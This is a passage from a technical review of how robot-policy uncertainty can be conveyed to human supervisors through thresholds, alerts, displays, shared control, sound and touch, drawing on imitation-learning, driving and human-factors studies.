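Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, address changing conditions with a method called ConformalDAgger. It places an interval around each action the policy proposes, meant to contain the action the expert would choose. Whenever the expert supplies an action, the software adjusts the width q:

new q = old q + (γ / p) × (err − α)

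In this formula, err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the share of errors the builder will accept, γ is a step size, and p is now the probability of receiving an expert action at that moment. If no expert action arrives, the interval's width does not change.

Suppose α = 0.1, γ is one millimetre, and the expert supplies an action at every step. An error widens the interval by 0.9 millimetres and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.1 millimetres, so the width settles where one prediction in ten is wrong. If the expert supplies an action at only a fifth of the steps, each adjustment is five times as large to compensate for the steps without an expert action.

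Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of errors approaches α over a long run, even if conditions change. The proof requires the probability of feedback to be known, which the researchers arranged by having their interface prompt the person at random 20 per cent of the time. If a supervisor takes over only when the pin tilts, that probability is unknown. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only in the limit, while real runs are short. Their algorithm also resets the width to its starting value at the beginning of each episode.

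In one simulated test, the expert changed where a robot should set down a cup. The share of steps under expert control rose from about 20 to 60 per cent with ConformalDAgger and to about 30 per cent with an ensemble, and the retrained policy followed the new preference more closely. The methods behaved alike when the expert kept the same goal, and also when the robot started from a new position, which is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar pin. A real robot arm wiping a whiteboard asked for more help after the person switched from a straight stroke to a zigzag.

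ConformalDAgger therefore mainly detects that the policy's actions no longer match the supervisor's. This is useful when work instructions change, but detecting that a pin is about to jam is a different problem. The method also doesn't specify how to set the alert threshold. The robot asks for help when the interval exceeds a certain width, which the researchers tuned by hand in the simulation so that early requests would be rare.

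### Two thresholds to prevent flicker

A score that hovers around a single threshold crosses it again and again. The tone stutters, or control passes back and forth several times in one insertion. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, describe the cost of these switches as

burden = s × C + D

where C is the number of switches, s is the time each one takes and D is the time the supervisor spends steering, all measured in robot actions. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches and cost 20s + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each involve four switches and cost 4s + 20.

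LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to switch control less often. The software calls the supervisor when it predicts that the policy's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than an upper threshold. While the supervisor steers, the software can measure this difference directly, and it returns control to the policy only when the difference falls below a lower threshold. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds a *hysteresis band*. A room thermostat uses the same kind of gap to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds.

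Hoque and colleagues compared this rule with SafeDAgger, an earlier method with a single threshold. In three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger made 79, 56 and 46 per cent fewer switches than SafeDAgger. They then ran ten trials of each method on a real robot, which had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle.

| Method | Successful trials | Switches | Supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|
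| Policy alone | 0 | – | – |
| One threshold (SafeDAgger) | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| Two thresholds (LazyDAgger) | 8 | 21 | 43 |

Both methods used the same criterion to call the supervisor, so the difference came from when they returned control. With a single threshold, the supervisor often lost control before the cloth was past the difficult part. Two thresholds required slightly more steering, but the total burden was lower if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as one action. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the robot did not call the supervisor, which a lower second threshold cannot correct.

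The results depend on the choice of thresholds. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, ran LazyDAgger with several pairs of thresholds on simulated control tasks and found it more sensitive to the choice than their own method. Their method calls the expert when the robot strays too far from the region that the expert's runs pass through at that point in the task. This requires tracking how far along a run is, which is easy for a timed insertion but difficult for a task that people perform at varying speeds.

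The thresholds for starting and stopping a cue both have to apply to the score itself, because no human action is available until the supervisor steers. The tone might start at the 99th percentile of past scores and stop only when the score falls below the median, where ThriftyDAgger sets its lower threshold for risk.

A *persistence rule* filters out brief spikes by sounding the alert only if the score stays above the threshold for several steps in a row. If noise pushed the score over the threshold in 5 per cent of steps, independently each time, it would do so in both of two consecutive steps only 0.25 per cent of the time. Neighbouring scores are correlated, so the real reduction is smaller. Averaging has a similar effect. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* smooths its scores over 50 samples and gives the most recent ones the greatest weight. Both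 techniques delay the alert. For example, requiring the score to stay high for half a second shortens the lead time by half a second.

A *cooldown rule* blocks new alerts for a set time after one sounds. It spares a supervisor who has just checked the arm and found nothing wrong from another immediate alert, but it could also hide a second problem. At the bench, the cooldown should end when the arm picks up a new pin, because the earlier check didn't cover that pin. After adding any rules, the builder needs to measure the false-alarm rate and the lead time again with all of them switched on.

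### Lead time as a sum

An alert leaves the supervisor enough time only if

lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

If the supervisor takes 1 second to look up, 1.5 seconds to judge the tilt, and 1.5 seconds to take the controller and stop the descent, the alert must come at least 4 seconds before the pin catches. For an arm descending at 10 millimetres a second, that means alerting while the pin is at least 40 millimetres above the rim. The warnings in *LM-X* came less than 2 seconds before failure on average, too late for this supervisor to understand the problem.

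#### Measured times from driving

Most measurements of how long people need to take over come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent.

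An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds on an empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

Some drivers take far longer than the average. A system that allows only the mean time will therefore leave many of them without control when they need it. And the first input only begins the correction. Liang and colleagues add a buffer for the rest and define

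time budget = takeover time + buffer

Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

Giving drivers more time to take over does not always help. Drivers with very little time tend to overreact, but if a request comes long before any visible problem, they may take it for a false alarm. They also take over more slowly when they have more time. In one experiment, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds to 3.47 seconds with a budget of 11 seconds.

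#### Why the times may not carry over

These numbers are a poor basis for deciding how early to cue the supervisor of a robot arm. A driver sits facing the road with the wheel within reach and has practised the task for years. The supervisor may be looking at another machine, and may have to pick up a controller and match its position to the gripper's. A takeover request also requires the driver to act, while a cue requires the supervisor to decide whether to act, which probably takes longer. On the other hand, an arm can usually stop safely, unlike a car in moving traffic.

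Liang and colleagues warn that, even within driving, response times measured in simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars. The builder should therefore measure response times at the bench, with supervisors who are doing their normal work and do not expect the alert. A sensible target is the time within which 95 per cent of responses are complete.

#### Waiting for better evidence

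An earlier alert gives the supervisor more time but rests on weaker evidence. In the cost rule, a falls as the pin approaches the rim, while the score separates good insertions from bad more accurately. The invented figures below compare three alert times for 100 insertions that all look slightly suspicious five seconds before contact. Ten of them will jam, and again L = 20 and c = 1.

| Time before contact | Alerts | Jams among them | Chance that help works | Jams averted | Net saving |
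|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 3 seconds | 30 | 9 | 80% | 7.2 | 114 |
| 1 second | 10 | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 6 |

The first row already meets the cost rule, since 0.10 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8. But waiting two more seconds saves more, because it drops the alerts for 69 harmless insertions and only one jam, and help still works most of the time. The cost rule compares alerting now with not alerting, so a builder who has time to wait should also compare alerting now with alerting a moment later.

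### Rewinding instead of warning earlier

Sometimes the robot can give the supervisor more time by going back. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, used this method to collect corrections for a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands:

1. Software keeps the last five seconds of the robot's positions in memory.
2. When the operator judges that the robot is about to fail, they choose a moment within those five seconds, and the robot returns to the position it had then.
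3. A screen shows the operator's hand pose beside the robot's, so that the operator can match them before taking over.
4. Over two seconds, the commands to the robot's hand change smoothly from the policy's last command to the operator's live movements.

Rewinding lets the correction start from before the error grew, even if the operator reacted only once it was visible. Matching and blending the hand poses also prevents a sudden jerk when the operator takes over. After training on 50 such corrections, the robot passed a marker from one hand to the other in 65 per cent of 20 trials, up from 10 per cent, and another 50 corrections raised this to 70 per cent. These results concern corrections as training data. Zhu and colleagues did not compare takeovers with and without rewinding, and the operator received no cue to intervene.

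Rewinding restores the robot's position but not the state of the objects it handles. The researchers could not use it on a task in which the robot turned a marker within its hand, because returning the fingers to their earlier pose would not have turned the marker back. At the bench, the arm could lift a tilted pin off the rim and let the supervisor straighten it. A pin that has slipped in the gripper will still be crooked after the arm goes back, and rewinding will not help if the pin has bent.

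Where rewinding works, the supervisor has until something breaks to intervene, rather than until the pin touches the rim. An alert triggered by light contact could then be early enough, and it would rest on much better evidence than one given before contact. But the memory must contain a good position when the supervisor responds. If the alert sounds one second after the pin begins to tilt and the supervisor needs five seconds to react, a five-second memory does not reach back far enough. Software can avoid this by saving the stored positions when the alert sounds, before newer ones overwrite them.

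## Choosing between a continuous display, an alert and a change of control

A builder with a working score can present it to the supervisor in four ways, which differ in how much of the decision the supervisor keeps.

| Form of cue | What the system decides | What the supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous display, such as a bar | Nothing beyond the score itself | When to look, which level matters, whether to intervene |
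| Graded alert with two or more levels | When to call, and how urgently | Whether to look at once, whether to intervene |
| Single alert | When to call | Whether to intervene |
| Shift of control | When to hand over control, and how much | How to steer |

A continuous display gives the supervisor the most information but also the most work, because it helps only when the supervisor is looking at it. The experiments on continuous displays, alerts and changes of control involved aircraft, cars, drones and mobile robots, and none used a robot arm running a learned policy.

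### Continuous displays in aircraft, cars and mobile robots

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The first group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the second also saw its current confidence, updated as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

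In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) examined how such a display changes where people look. Thirty-four people searched for targets on a tablet during a 20-minute motorway journey in a simulated automated car. Fog reduced visibility to one of four levels. A control group had no display. The other group had a drawing of a beating heart on the instrument panel, whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, both groups received the same request to take over, seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle.

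Drivers who had the heart display came within 2.8 seconds of a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the control group, and they swerved less sharply. They did not touch the controls significantly sooner. The display seems to have helped by preparing them, since they also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the journey. As the fog thickened before the takeover, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by about 22 percentage points. The control group could see the fog just as well but did not shift their attention.

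The display helped people prepare to take over, but those who had it completed fewer searches, even when it showed the lowest uncertainty, and reported more effort. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at the display, and they disliked having to keep checking it. The test also used an ideal signal. The heart rate followed the fog exactly, and the only failure came when both were at their maximum, whereas a policy's uncertainty score often rises when nothing is wrong.

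The closest evidence for supervisors of robots comes from *Robot Health Indicator*, a pilot study by Ramesh, Englund and colleagues (2023). Eight people supervised a simulated wheeled robot in a search-and-rescue setting while also judging whether pairs of three-dimensional objects were the same. The robot drove itself between waypoints, and the operator could take over with a joystick at any time. In one condition, the screen included a bar showing the robot's "health", an estimate from 0 to 1 of how well it could work despite obstacles, rough ground and sensor noise. The bar faded from green through amber to red.

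| Measure | With health bar | Without health bar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unhealthy time under manual control | 65% | 45% |
| Share of the run in which the robot was unhealthy | 62% | 78% |
| Time to complete the run | 174 seconds | 175 seconds |
| Correct answers on the object task | 90% | 95% |

The differences in manual control and object-task accuracy were statistically significant, but the difference in unhealthy time was not. The bar therefore changed when people took over and made them less accurate on the object task, without a demonstrated benefit to the robot. Workload ratings were almost identical in the two conditions, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues also seem to have used a different arena for each condition, which could explain some of the differences. Health measures how badly the surroundings are affecting the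 robot, not how uncertain a policy is about its next action.

One participant thought the number beside the bar was a timer. Another found that green and red showed clearly who should drive, but did not know what to do when the bar was amber. Several suggestions were in effect requests for an alert, such as adding a sound or making the bar blink once health fell past a threshold.

### Why trust rose in one study and fell in another

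Two driving studies from 2013 reached opposite results on trust. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some participants a drawing of an uncertain face on the instrument panel when the automation was uncertain. All participants did other tasks while the simulated car drove itself, and each experienced both a more and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol had more time left before a collision. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet gave it higher trust ratings.

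Helldin, Falkman and colleagues used seven bars on the instrument panel, one for each level of uncertainty. According to the summary by Kunze and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but still took over faster than drivers who did not. The drivers who saw the bars also trusted the automation less. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out this contrast with the face symbol in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*.

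Two differences between the displays could explain this. The face appeared only in unclear situations, so its absence may have reassured people for the rest of the drive, whereas a row of bars is a constant reminder that the system is uncertain. A face may also invite trust because it looks human. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the two experiments also differed in other ways.

A builder should aim for a display that helps the supervisor trust the robot more when it is reliable and less when it isn't, rather than one that raises or lowers trust overall. An average over the whole session may not show whether this happens. Kunze and colleagues asked for trust ratings at several points in the journey, and ratings fell as the fog thickened only among drivers who had the display. A display could therefore be working well whether it raises or lowers average trust.

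### When confidence information did not help

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report a result that conflicts with the study of pilots. They asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Factors such as rain altered these values. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right in 75 per cent of missions. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle.

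The experiment varied two kinds of information. For 100 missions, participants saw only how much weight the adviser gave each criterion. For the other 100, they also saw bar charts of its calculations, including the factors it had taken into account, so they could see if it had overlooked one. Tatasciore and colleagues call this fuller account *transparency*. For 67 participants, every recommendation also had a label describing the adviser as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 60 and 90 per cent, which were also the true rates.

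| Condition | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Brief explanation | 86% | 72% |
| Full explanation | 91% | 73% |
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% |
| Confidence label | 89% | 72% |
| Missions labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| Missions labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

The full explanation helped people tell good advice from bad, made them faster, lowered their workload ratings and raised their trust. The confidence label had no overall effect on any of these measures and did not make the explanation more useful.

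Participants used the label, agreeing more readily when the adviser was highly confident and being more sceptical when it was not, but they became no better at telling which recommendations were wrong. The two labels were equally common, so the extra agreement and extra scepticism roughly cancelled out. The same paper cites two earlier studies by Bartlett and McCarley, in which an aid helped people judge whether a pattern contained more blue or orange dots. Those studies showed the aid's certainty as a numeric rating, odds such as 39 to 1, or a percentage, and none of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

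#### What differed from the study of pilots

The most important difference is how much the confidence level changed the best response. Tatasciore and colleagues explain that the aid in the icing study was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high but only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so. The same rule would have hurt the students, because advice labelled "somewhat confident" was still right more often than not.

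The students also had little to gain by checking the doubtful recommendations themselves. They chose correctly in about 83 per cent of practice missions without the adviser. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and worked out the rest unaided with the same accuracy, they would have been right in 86 or 87 per cent of missions. Judging by the rates in the table, participants without the label were already right in about 84 per cent.

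A second reason, Tatasciore and colleagues suggest, is that their participants had nothing else to do. Someone with a single task and enough time can check every recommendation, so a label showing which ones to check helps less. The studies also differed in their participants and in the timing of decisions. The students made one final choice per mission, while the instructor pilots could watch the aircraft respond and change course.

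At the assembly bench, an alert resembles the students' label more than the pilots' display. Even at the strict threshold in the earlier worked example, only 42 per cent of alerts were correct, so a supervisor who took the controls at every alert would usually interrupt a good insertion. The alert is still worthwhile because a quick check is much less disruptive than a jam. It should therefore prompt the supervisor to check, and training should teach supervisors that most alerts will not require an intervention.

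For the transparency result, accepting the adviser's plan corresponds to letting the robot continue, and rejecting it corresponds to stepping in. The full explanation reduced needless rejections from 14 to 9 per cent of the correct plans, but people still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong ones. If this carried over to robots, an explanation would reduce unnecessary interventions without helping supervisors catch more failures.

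### Single and graded alerts

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) comes close to testing whether an alert adds anything to a continuous display. In the experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect a road for potholes. At each checkpoint, they chose between automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather but only 50 per cent in bad weather, when a person could do better. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection currently was.

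Participants who had only this indicator kept using automatic inspection after it had become the worse choice. Other groups also received an alert from the software when a participant chose automatic inspection in bad weather after making the same mistake at either of the previous two checkpoints. These alerts changed participants' behaviour, but only one of the groups became significantly better at choosing between the two kinds of inspection.

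The trigger in this experiment was the person's behaviour, not the machine's uncertainty alone. A builder could do the same at the bench by sounding the tone only when the score is high and the supervisor is looking away. This would spare an attentive supervisor many alerts, but it would need reliable gaze tracking, and a person can look at a pin without noticing its tilt. Okamura and Yamada also set the reliability of the automatic inspection themselves, so they knew when manual inspection was better. A builder at the bench would not have that knowledge.

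A *likelihood alarm* is an alert with levels that show how likely a problem is. For example, it might add "potentially too high" to an ordinary alarm's "OK" and "too high". Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek, Manzey and others in which people performed better with likelihood alarms than with ordinary ones. They note that in the studies that found such benefits, participants also had a second task without automation. The extra level can help someone in that position decide whether to leave the second task at once or finish a step first.

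In the earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, moving from the strict to the loose threshold added 82 alerts but caught only four more failures. A graded alert lets the builder keep both thresholds, with an insistent tone above the strict one and a softer tone between the two. If a soft tone takes only a quick glance and so carries half the penalty of an ordinary interruption, the total penalty falls to about 115, compared with 154 for the strict threshold alone and 156 for the loose one.

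That saving assumes that a quick glance reveals the same four failures as a full interruption would, and that the supervisor keeps glancing at a tone that is right only one time in 20. If they start ignoring the soft tone, they get roughly the benefit of the strict threshold, plus some noise. The amber bar in the robot pilot also shows why each level needs its own instruction, because "glance when you reach a stopping point" and "look now" are easier to follow than "moderate" and "high".

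### Shifting control as uncertainty rises

The system can also respond to uncertainty by changing how much the person steers. A common method blends the two sources of control:

command = α × human input + (1 − α) × robot input

Here α is the person's share of control, from 0 (the robot alone) to 1 (the person alone). A gradual shift would raise α as uncertainty grows.

Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, built such a system for a robot arm on a platform that hangs from a cable. The operator, who may be out of sight of the robot, moves a second arm by hand and feels forces through it. A neural network estimates the position and orientation of a target, such as the handle of an industrial valve, and software turns this estimate into forces that guide the operator's movement towards the target. A covariance matrix Σ describes the uncertainty in the estimate. The system adds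 up the variances on the diagonal of Σ. If the total exceeds a threshold β, set at the upper end of the totals seen in normal operation, the system sets α to 1, which switches the guidance off. Otherwise α is ½.

SPIRIT therefore switches between two levels of authority, although the formula would allow a gradual shift. A headset displays the uncertainty and the current share of control, so the operator can see why the guidance has disappeared. The operator can also change the share with a foot pedal.

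Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used SPIRIT to grasp a valve. With guidance, all succeeded, in an average of 62 seconds. With the same headset and force feedback but no guidance, 93 per cent succeeded, in an average of 149 seconds. The researchers then made the perception fail. When SPIRIT could turn off the guidance, all the participants still succeeded, in an average of 78 seconds, but when the faulty guidance stayed on, only 40 per cent did.

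To protect the hardware, the researchers imitated the faulty guidance by shaking its target back and forth ten times a second, so the exact size of the advantage means little. The comparison shows that removing bad guidance is better than leaving it on, but the effect of the switch cannot be separated from that of the display, because no group both saw the uncertainty and had to turn off the guidance with a pedal. Participants did rate the headset and force feedback as helpful for understanding the robot's confidence and authority.

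#### Why blending is harder for a supervisor

SPIRIT's operators always had their hands on the controls and supplied at least half of the command. When the guidance stopped, they continued a movement they were already making. The supervisor of a learned policy normally contributes nothing, so α starts at 0. Raising it while the supervisor is looking elsewhere would leave the arm with too little steering.

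Blending can also turn two good plans into a bad one. Suppose the policy commands a move of 2 millimetres to the left to get the pin past a clamp, and the supervisor commands 3 millimetres to the right. With α = 0.4, the sideways command is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0, and the pin goes straight into the clamp. An operator with force feedback would feel the policy pulling the other way and could give in or push harder, but someone with a simple hand controller would not feel the conflict. At the bench, it is safer to stop the arm before transferring full control, or to let the supervisor take full control at once.

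Shifting control to the person also assumes that they can manage the task alone. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot ensure success where remote control by itself is inadequate. If glare hides the hole from both the policy and the supervisor's camera view, handing over control does not solve the problem.

### What to show

The simplest display shows the raw score, but a supervisor can't interpret an ensemble variance of 1.4, and the same number may mean something different after retraining. A raw score can still help an engineer diagnose the policy. Before showing the score to a supervisor, the builder should use the test runs to convert it into a calibrated probability of failure.

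This probability keeps its meaning when the policy changes, as long as the builder repeats the calibration. However, a probability that warrants attention can look too small to matter. If one pin in 200 jams and the supervisor should look up at a probability of 5 per cent, a bar that runs from 0 to 100 per cent would be almost empty at that point. A better bar would place the 5 per cent cut-off at its midpoint and mark it clearly. Words such as "unlikely" are an alternative, but people may not know which probabilities they cover. Tatasciore and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching participants the number behind each label.

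A display can also show why the system is uncertain and where the uncertainty lies. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research that found abstract displays might obscure the source of uncertainty. In that research, colouring the objects an automated car had recognised, directly in the driver's view, improved awareness of the situation without changing trust or mental load. However, after a simulator study of displays that separated uncertainty by driving function, Kunze warned about the added workload (*Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, 2019).

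The adviser in the vehicle study could show its exact calculation, but a learned policy has no comparable list of reasons. With an ensemble, software could still usefully draw each network's planned path over the camera image. At the clamp, the supervisor would see two tidy groups of lines, one on each side, and could let the arm continue. With an unfamiliar brass pin, the lines would scatter. The picture could help the supervisor tell a harmless choice from real uncertainty, which a single number cannot do. It would not reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

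### Matching the form to the job

The time available rules out some options. Fog and ice can build up over many seconds or minutes, so a supervisor has time to notice a rising bar and prepare. A pin can tilt and catch within a few seconds. If the score is high for only two seconds before contact and the supervisor glances at the bar every ten seconds, they will see the rise about one time in five. An alert is better here, as long as the supervisor can respond before the pin catches. When even an alert leaves too little time, the system should stop the arm and then call the supervisor.

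Rare failures also favour an alert. People lose vigilance when they watch a bar that stays low for 100 minutes at a time, just as they do when they watch a robot that rarely fails. A continuous display suits periods when uncertainty changes often and the supervisor is already attentive, such as the first days after retraining or a trial with new parts. It lets the supervisor learn which situations are difficult for the policy, and the builder can hide it once failures become rare.

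A supervisor with another task needs a signal they will notice without regularly checking for it. Kunze reports that a display designed for the edge of attention required less monitoring than the heart display and kept its benefits, but an alert is the simpler choice when the other task is demanding. Graded levels are worth adding if the supervisor can postpone a response, for instance to finish a measurement, but not if every alert needs an answer within two seconds. A supervisor who has no other task and watches the arm closely may gain little from any confidence display, as the students did, but could benefit from seeing the policy's planned actions.

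An automatic change in the share of control fits work in which the person is already steering and can finish the task without help. For a supervisor who has only been watching, the builder can use an alert that sounds a tone and opens a display of the robot's intended paths. The tone prompts the supervisor to look at the bench, and the display helps them decide whether to pick up the controller.

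## Sight, sound and touch in the design of alerts

A supervisor can hear a tone or see a picture of the robot's intended paths. Sight, hearing and touch differ in how much detail they convey and how much they disturb other work, so a builder has to decide what information to present through each.

| Channel | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Shows detail and location, and stays available for a second look | Works only if the supervisor looks at it, and competes with the camera view |
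| Sound | Reaches someone who is looking elsewhere | Interrupts, annoys, and carries little detail unless it is speech, which takes time |
| Touch | Private, and works in a noisy room | Needs hardware against the skin, and offers few distinct signals |

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish the uses of screens from those of sound and touch. A screen can show many continuously changing values, such as the places a robot has learned to reach. Sound and touch suit a few distinct signals, such as a wristband that vibrates when the robot enters a region where it is uncertain. The review leaves open whether a vibration can convey how uncertain the robot is.

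### Adding sound and touch to a visual warning

Drivers reacted faster and stayed in their lane better when a tone accompanied flashing icons, in an experiment described in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites evidence that sounds are harder to interpret without a visual cue.

According to the same review, Politis and colleagues found in 2013 and 2015 that people generally preferred warnings that combined several senses, but that annoyance rose with each added sense, especially when touch was the third. In 2015 they also found that speech worked well for warnings that gave the reason for a takeover.

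Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, tested a display that used all three senses. Forty people aged 39 to 65 drove a simulated car that steered and kept its distance by itself, in three sessions a week apart. Sharp bends, missing lane markings, fog and slow traffic could each make some or all of the automation stop working. One group had an ordinary instrument panel that showed whether the automation was on. The other group also had:

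- a cloud on the panel that turned yellow and then red as a limit approached, with an icon and a short text;
- two or three descending notes when the automation stopped;
- a steering wheel that became stiffer while the automation was steering and gave three jerks when it stopped.

The extra signals improved driving in fog. After the automation stopped there, drivers with the signals strayed about 0.30 metres from the middle of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for drivers without them. (These figures come from the paper's table, because its text swaps the two groups.) Driving did not differ significantly between the groups in the other three situations. Drivers with the extra signals reported a higher workload, at 21.6 out of 60 compared with 16.2, and their trust in the automation grew more from the first session to the last.

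Before sharp bends, drivers with the extra signals spent about five times as much of their time looking at the instrument panel as drivers without them. In fog they looked at it no more than the other group did, but it was in fog that they drove better. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that these drivers noticed the coloured cloud with their peripheral vision. The experiment tested all the signals together, so the notes or the jerks could also explain the result.

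A supervisor at the assembly bench could face the same competition for attention, because a detailed warning on a separate screen draws their eyes away from the pin when its angle matters most.

### Sounds that people can work with

*Sonification* turns data into sound other than speech, such as a continuous tone whose pitch follows the uncertainty score. Simmons, Bremner and colleagues (2024) used it in *The Ballad of the Bots* for people overseeing four simulated robots exploring a nuclear site in virtual reality. Sounds conveyed the levels of radiation, temperature and flammable gas around a robot.

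The researchers compared two sets of sounds, with 25 people using each. One set imitated familiar things, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter for radiation. The other followed common practice in sonification, such as a pitch that rose with the radiation level.

Participants rated mental demand at 69 with the familiar sounds and 54 with the conventional ones, and they found the familiar set's alarms more annoying. But six of the 15 people who commented on the conventional sounds had trouble telling them apart, while none of the 15 who commented on the familiar sounds reported this. In a separate online test, people listened for the moment when a hazard reached its peak. They answered less accurately with the imitation of flowing gas than with three of the other five sounds, so a sound that suits its subject can still be a poor guide to the hazard's level.

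Neither set of sounds seems suitable for a whole shift. In one group 58 per cent of people, and in the other 77 per cent, disagreed that they would be happy to hear the sounds all day at work. The study had no silent condition, so it can't show whether the sounds helped people supervise the robots.

Sound also becomes confusing when several robots use it at once. In early trials, Simmons and colleagues found that listening to live readings from four robots quickly became congested and stressful, so their final design played only one robot's readings at a time. The same problem would arise in a room with several benches. Several robots can share sound more easily if they use short alerts, particularly if each alert seems to come from its robot's direction, as in this system.

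### Saying what is wrong

A supervisor who hears a tone knows to look, but not what to look for. Gundappa and colleagues tested whether a message could help. They showed 400 people online videos of a simulated autonomous drone running into trouble, such as strong wind at high altitude. Each video ended with a ten-second takeover request, which began with a beep. Participants then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as descending or landing. They were split into five groups of 80, and each group received a different kind of request. The table gives the share of correct choices for three of the groups.

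| Request | All 20 scenarios | 13 selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 49% | 49% |
| Beep and highlighted icons | 51% | 57% |
| Beep, highlighted icons and a spoken sentence | 57% | 68% |

The researchers chose the 13 scenarios after looking at the results and ran their significance tests only on those scenarios. The gain of 19 percentage points is therefore probably an overestimate, and the gain of 8 or 9 points across all the scenarios is a safer estimate.

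Five of the excluded scenarios show a weakness of such messages. In these scenarios, the drone had a broken propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path. Many participants noticed the fault and chose to land, although another icon showed that landing was impossible there. The message had drawn their attention to the fault but not to the limit on how they could respond. Several participants said they would have liked a hint about the solution. At the bench, a supervisor who learns that a pin is tilted might lift the arm straight into a clamp, so a good message would also warn of unsafe actions.

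The other two groups received variations on the spoken request. One heard fragments, such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", which took 2.1 seconds instead of 3.2 for a full sentence. The fragments did not make choices faster or more accurate, but nobody could choose an action until the ten seconds were over, so the experiment gave shorter messages no advantage. For the last group, each icon lit up only when the voice mentioned it, which did not help either. Participants had no second task, so the results do not show how well people would take in a spoken message while doing other work.

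Written messages also take time to read. In the driving study, the extra signals improved drivers' understanding of the automation's limits in bends and slow traffic, where information stayed on the panel for 20 and 8 seconds respectively. They did not improve it in fog or when markings were missing. In those cases the information appeared for only 3 seconds, and Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have had time to read it.

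For a learned policy, the software often can't identify what is wrong. High ensemble variance could come from a tilted pin, glare or a harmless choice of route, so the message should name only what the software has measured. It can read "unfamiliar view" when the observation is far from the training data, or "no progress" when the task has stalled. A guess at the cause could direct the supervisor's attention to the wrong place.

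### Touch where the hands already are

Researchers have used haptic (touch-based) displays to convey a learned policy's uncertainty. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues (2021) put an inflatable plastic sleeve around a robot arm and raised the sleeve's pressure as the policy became less certain. They calculated uncertainty with the ensemble method of Menda and colleagues.

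Ten people taught the arm three tidying tasks by guiding it by hand. The researchers had already trained a policy on demonstrations that left out either the start or the end of each task. Participants first guided the arm through the whole task to find out where the policy was uncertain, then demonstrated only that part again. Each person tried three displays: the sleeve on the arm, an inflatable bag on the table, and a percentage on a computer screen.

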